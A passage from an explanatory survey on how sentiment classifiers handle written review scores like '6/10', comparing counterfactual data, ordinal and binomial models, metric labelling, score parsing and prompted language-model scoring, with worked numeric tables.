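(The paper's introduction gives 81.7% instead of 81.5%.) The last two rows are the fairest comparison because the amount of data is the same. The rewrites helped the BiLSTM greatly. With them, BERT scored 1.7 points lower on original reviews and 9 points higher on rewritten ones.

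Some of that gain may come from learning the workers' style, since a BERT model could tell originals from rewrites 77% of the time. Results on other sites are better evidence. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews and 89.4% on Yelp reviews when trained on the mixture, compared with 80.0% and 85.3% when trained on the same number of originals.

Later results are mixed. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that machine-written edits of IMDb reviews worked better as training data than the workers' edits on most outside test sets, though not on other human-written edits. In a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited examples helped no more than adding the same amount of ordinary data.

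None of this would teach a model much about scores of 5 and 6. In the workers' example, they changed 3 stars out of 10 to 8 and also changed the prose. If they had changed only the score, the pair would show only that the threshold in that review lies somewhere between 3 and 8, and the ordinary IMDb labels already suggest a narrower range, from 4 to 7. Such a pair would also reward the model for following the score over the prose, which could make the jump steeper.

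Training on edited reviews could help if each review appeared in two versions, one with a 5 and one with a 6, and the labels allowed for doubt, such as the share of readers who call each version positive. Suppose 40% of readers call the version with a 5 positive, and 60% the version with a 6. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the two versions log-odds of −0.41 and +0.41, and a larger gap between them raises the loss. The proposal is reasonable, but there seems to be no published test of it.

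### Predicting the rating itself

A more direct remedy is to keep the middle ratings and train the model to predict the number of stars. Ordinal regression does this while using the order of the ratings. Suslov and Hashimoto (2026), in *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model*, use a version for a ten-point scale. The model reduces each text to one number, s, and learns nine thresholds, θ₁ < θ₂ < … < θ₉. The probability that the rating is above k is

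P(rating > k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − θₖ))

and the expected rating is 1 plus the sum of these nine probabilities.

For example, suppose the prose is neutral, s is three times the written score, and each threshold θₖ falls halfway between ratings k and k + 1, so that θₖ = 3(k + 0.5).

| Written score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(rating above 4) | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| P(rating above 5) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
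| P(rating above 6) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Expected rating | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Expected rating, no training reviews rated 5 or 6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7.2 |

The "above 5" row is the same as the toy two-way classifier with w = 3 and t = 5.5. Each threshold is still a fairly sharp switch, and more training could make it sharper, but the expected rating rises one point at a time because the nine switches are spread along the scale.

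The last row shows why a new training method isn't enough for the labelled IMDb data. The data has no reviews rated 5 or 6, so every training review rated above 4 is also rated above 6, and the model can't learn separate thresholds for "above 4", "above 5" and "above 6". If all three thresholds fall at 5.5 on the scale of written scores, the expected rating jumps by 1.9 between 5 and 6. The five-star versions of the Yelp and Amazon data suit this method better because they include three-star reviews.

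A binomial model is another way to limit the jump. *Learning Interpretable Text Signals for Structured Responses* (2026) treats a rating of one to five stars as zero to four successes in four trials, and predicts the probability of success from the text. On a ten-point scale there would be nine trials, so a 4 counts as three successes out of nine and a 7 as six. These fractions match the linear mapping that Maas and colleagues used for their word vectors in 2011. The best log-odds for ratings of 4, 5, 6 and 7 are −0.69, −0.22, +0.22 and +0.69. Each step is about 0.45, whereas the AWD-LSTM classifier's output rose by 5.6 between 6 and 7.

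Suslov and Hashimoto's results show that ordinal training can work on prose. They trained BERT models of several sizes on 10,889 sentences from novels, which a larger language model, Gemma 4 31B, had rated from 1 to 10. They compared the models' ratings with human ratings of 1,923 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. On the 305 sentences that people had rated below 4 or above 6, BERT-base was off by an average of 0.73 points and Gemma by 1.12. On the whole set, though, always predicting 5 gave the smallest average error, because most of the sentences were close to neutral. The study didn't compare ordinal regression with plain regression or a three-way classifier, so the benefit of the ordinal method is unclear.

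Pang and Lee used linear classifiers to compare several older methods on reviews by four critics. Regression, which predicts the rating as a number, did significantly better for two critics than a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class when there were four rating classes. With three classes, the separate classifiers did significantly better for all four.

Their own method, metric labelling, corrects a classifier's first choice by looking at similar reviews. For a review x, the classifier gives each possible label ℓ a preference, π(x, ℓ). The method finds the training reviews y most similar to x and picks the label with the lowest value of

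−π(x, ℓ) + α × Σ |ℓ − ℓ_y| × sim(x, y)

where ℓ_y is the rating of review y and α sets how much the neighbours count. Suppose a classifier slightly prefers 4 for a review, but its three nearest neighbours have ratings of 6, 6 and 7. With α = 0.1 and every similarity equal to 1, the method chooses 6:

| Possible label | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's preference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
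| Total distance from the neighbours' ratings | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

On a mixed set of 5,394 reviews by 496 critics, metric labelling modestly raised the separate classifiers' accuracy, from 65.4% to 66.3% with three classes and from 53.8% to 54.6% with four. The rating strings had been removed from all of these reviews, so the experiment did not test the effect of written scores. Pang and Lee also measured similarity by the share of positive sentences, which a "6/10" would hardly affect.

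It would take less work to keep an existing two-way classifier and divide its output into bands, one for each rating. Pang and Lee tried this too, and it did worse than the best of the other methods. They point out that a classifier trained on two labels may not become more confident as a review's rating rises from four stars to five. The AWD-LSTM classifier gave "7 out of 10" and "10 out of 10" the same output, so no choice of bands could separate them.

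*Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) trains a model to predict Yelp star ratings, with a penalty on how quickly the output changes as the input embeddings change. The penalty is meant to keep nearly identical reviews from getting very different ratings. It might soften a jump between "6" and "7" if their embeddings are close, but too strong a penalty could also weaken the model's response to small words that matter, such as "not".

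Star prediction also lowers label quality, because it brings back the middle ratings, which match the prose least well. Abaiyan and colleagues recommend checking ratings for domain-specific biases before training a classifier on them.

### Passing the score in as a number

A program could instead find the rating string, divide the numerator by the denominator, and give the result to the classifier as a separate input. "4/5" and "8/10" would both become 0.8, which would fix the AWD-LSTM model's clearest error. Human annotators follow a similar rule in *DravidianMultiModality*, converting a stated score out of five into one of five labels, from highly negative (1 or less) to highly positive (4 or more).

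Dividing a score by the maximum assumes that every scale starts at zero and that every reviewer uses it the same way. IMDb's scale runs from 1 to 10, so its midpoint is 5.5 and a 6 is slightly above it, whereas a 3 is the midpoint of a scale from one to five stars. The fractions 6/10 and 3/5 are equal, but measuring from the bottom of each scale gives 5/9, or 0.56, for the 6 and 2/4, or 0.50, for the 3.

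Differences between reviewers are harder to correct. Pang and Lee quote guidance from the review site Rotten Tomatoes that 2.5 stars out of 4 from Roger Ebert is always negative, while 2 stars out of 5 from Eric Lurio can be positive. Dividing each score by its maximum gives 0.63 for Ebert and 0.40 for Lurio, so the negative review gets the higher number. *Boost Phrase-level Polarity Labelling with Review-level Sentiment Classification* (2015) adjusts each rating by the user's average rating. This should help with generous and harsh graders, but it requires several ratings from the same person.

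The program also has to identify the reviewer's overall score. A pattern that matches a number, a slash and another number will also match the site's average, a grade for the photography and the date "8/3". A language model could probably pick out the right score more reliably, and ordinary code could then do the arithmetic. Most reviews contain no score, so the classifier would need a separate signal for a missing score to avoid treating it as zero.

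Even a perfect parser wouldn't guarantee a graded reading. If the classifier still trained on two labels with no middle ratings, it could learn a steep switch at 0.55 just as easily as one between 5 and 6. Parsing puts the scores on a common scale, but the classifier still needs middle ratings to learn the steps along it. Combining parsing with middle ratings seems the most promising of these proposals, but no published work has tested the combination on rating strings.

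### Asking a language model for a score

A prompted language model can return a number from 0 to 10 without any training on two-way labels. But almost all the recent evidence is about producing a graded score from prose, which is a different ability from reading a score that someone has written.

On that task, current models rank texts well. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models from 2026, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, score 5,000 film reviews on 16 scales. The rank correlation with human ratings was between 0.87 and 0.95. Weitl-Harms and Hastings (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment*, found correlations of up to 0.97 with expert scores for product feedback that contained no ratings, though with only 106 sets of comments.

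The scores are less graded than these correlations suggest. Jo and colleagues found that the models favoured whole numbers and the midpoint even when the instructions allowed decimals. Depending on the scale, only 8% to 27% of the film reviews landed in the middle third, somewhat fewer than in the human ratings. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length or whether it included negative numbers, moved 8% to 10% of the reviews into a different third. Adding a detailed rubric didn't make the scores more stable, and for film reviews it slightly increased the share that changed thirds.

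*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) also found scores bunched on a few values. Its best alternative was to fine-tune a model on pairs of texts, labeled by which should score higher. With as few as 1,000 pairs, the fine-tuned model could score texts better than a prompted model a hundred times larger. The same approach might suit written scores, since it is easy to generate pairs of reviews that are identical except for the score, such as "5/10" and "6/10".

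A 7 from one model may not mean the same as a 7 from another. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score the same 1,946 earnings calls. For sentiment, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.85, but the typical spread of the seven scores for a single call was about half the spread of all the scores. Across the 13 qualities they measured, averaging the models' scores made rankings more stable but did less to stabilize the level of the scores. A threshold chosen for one model therefore needs checking before use with another.

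Film fans who write "6/10" often have mixed feelings, and mixed or neutral text is known to be hard for sentiment classifiers to label. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tested five older models on neutral Twitter posts. The models labeled 62.5% to 90.2% of these posts positive or negative, compared with 27.3% for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on similar posts.

Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, found a different pattern when GPT-4o classified 150,030 fragments of film reviews. The model agreed with people on 68.0% of the neutral fragments and called 31.3% of the positive ones neutral. The two results don't conflict, because the texts were different and many were very short. Together they show that a model can err in either direction.

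*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), a company study, is the largest comparison with people's own ratings. GPT-4.1 had to infer the scores that about 10,000 baseball fans had given their day out, using only their comments. It came within one point for 67% of them. Among fans who gave a 7 or 8, it came within one point for 54%, and its predictions were 1.6 points too low on average. Three runs gave identical scores 87% of the time, so the errors were not random noise. Hong and colleagues think they occur because happy fans still write about the queues and the parking. Some fans may have repeated their score in the comment, but the results don't separate those cases.

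*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* provides the closest recent evidence on how models read a number. In the study, models graded answers from 0 to 5 after seeing a randomly chosen earlier score below 4. In the few models whose grade probabilities were examined, adding the earlier score and its accompanying details shifted those probabilities noticeably, but changing the score's value made comparatively little difference. This pattern was clearest in GPT-4.1. In the case tested, neither a warning to disregard the details nor an instruction to reason step by step reduced the overall effect.

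The presence of a low score mattered more than how low it was, which is close to the opposite of a graded reading. But there was good reason for the models to ignore an earlier grade, whereas a reviewer's own "6/10" is part of the opinion being rated. The models may well treat it differently.
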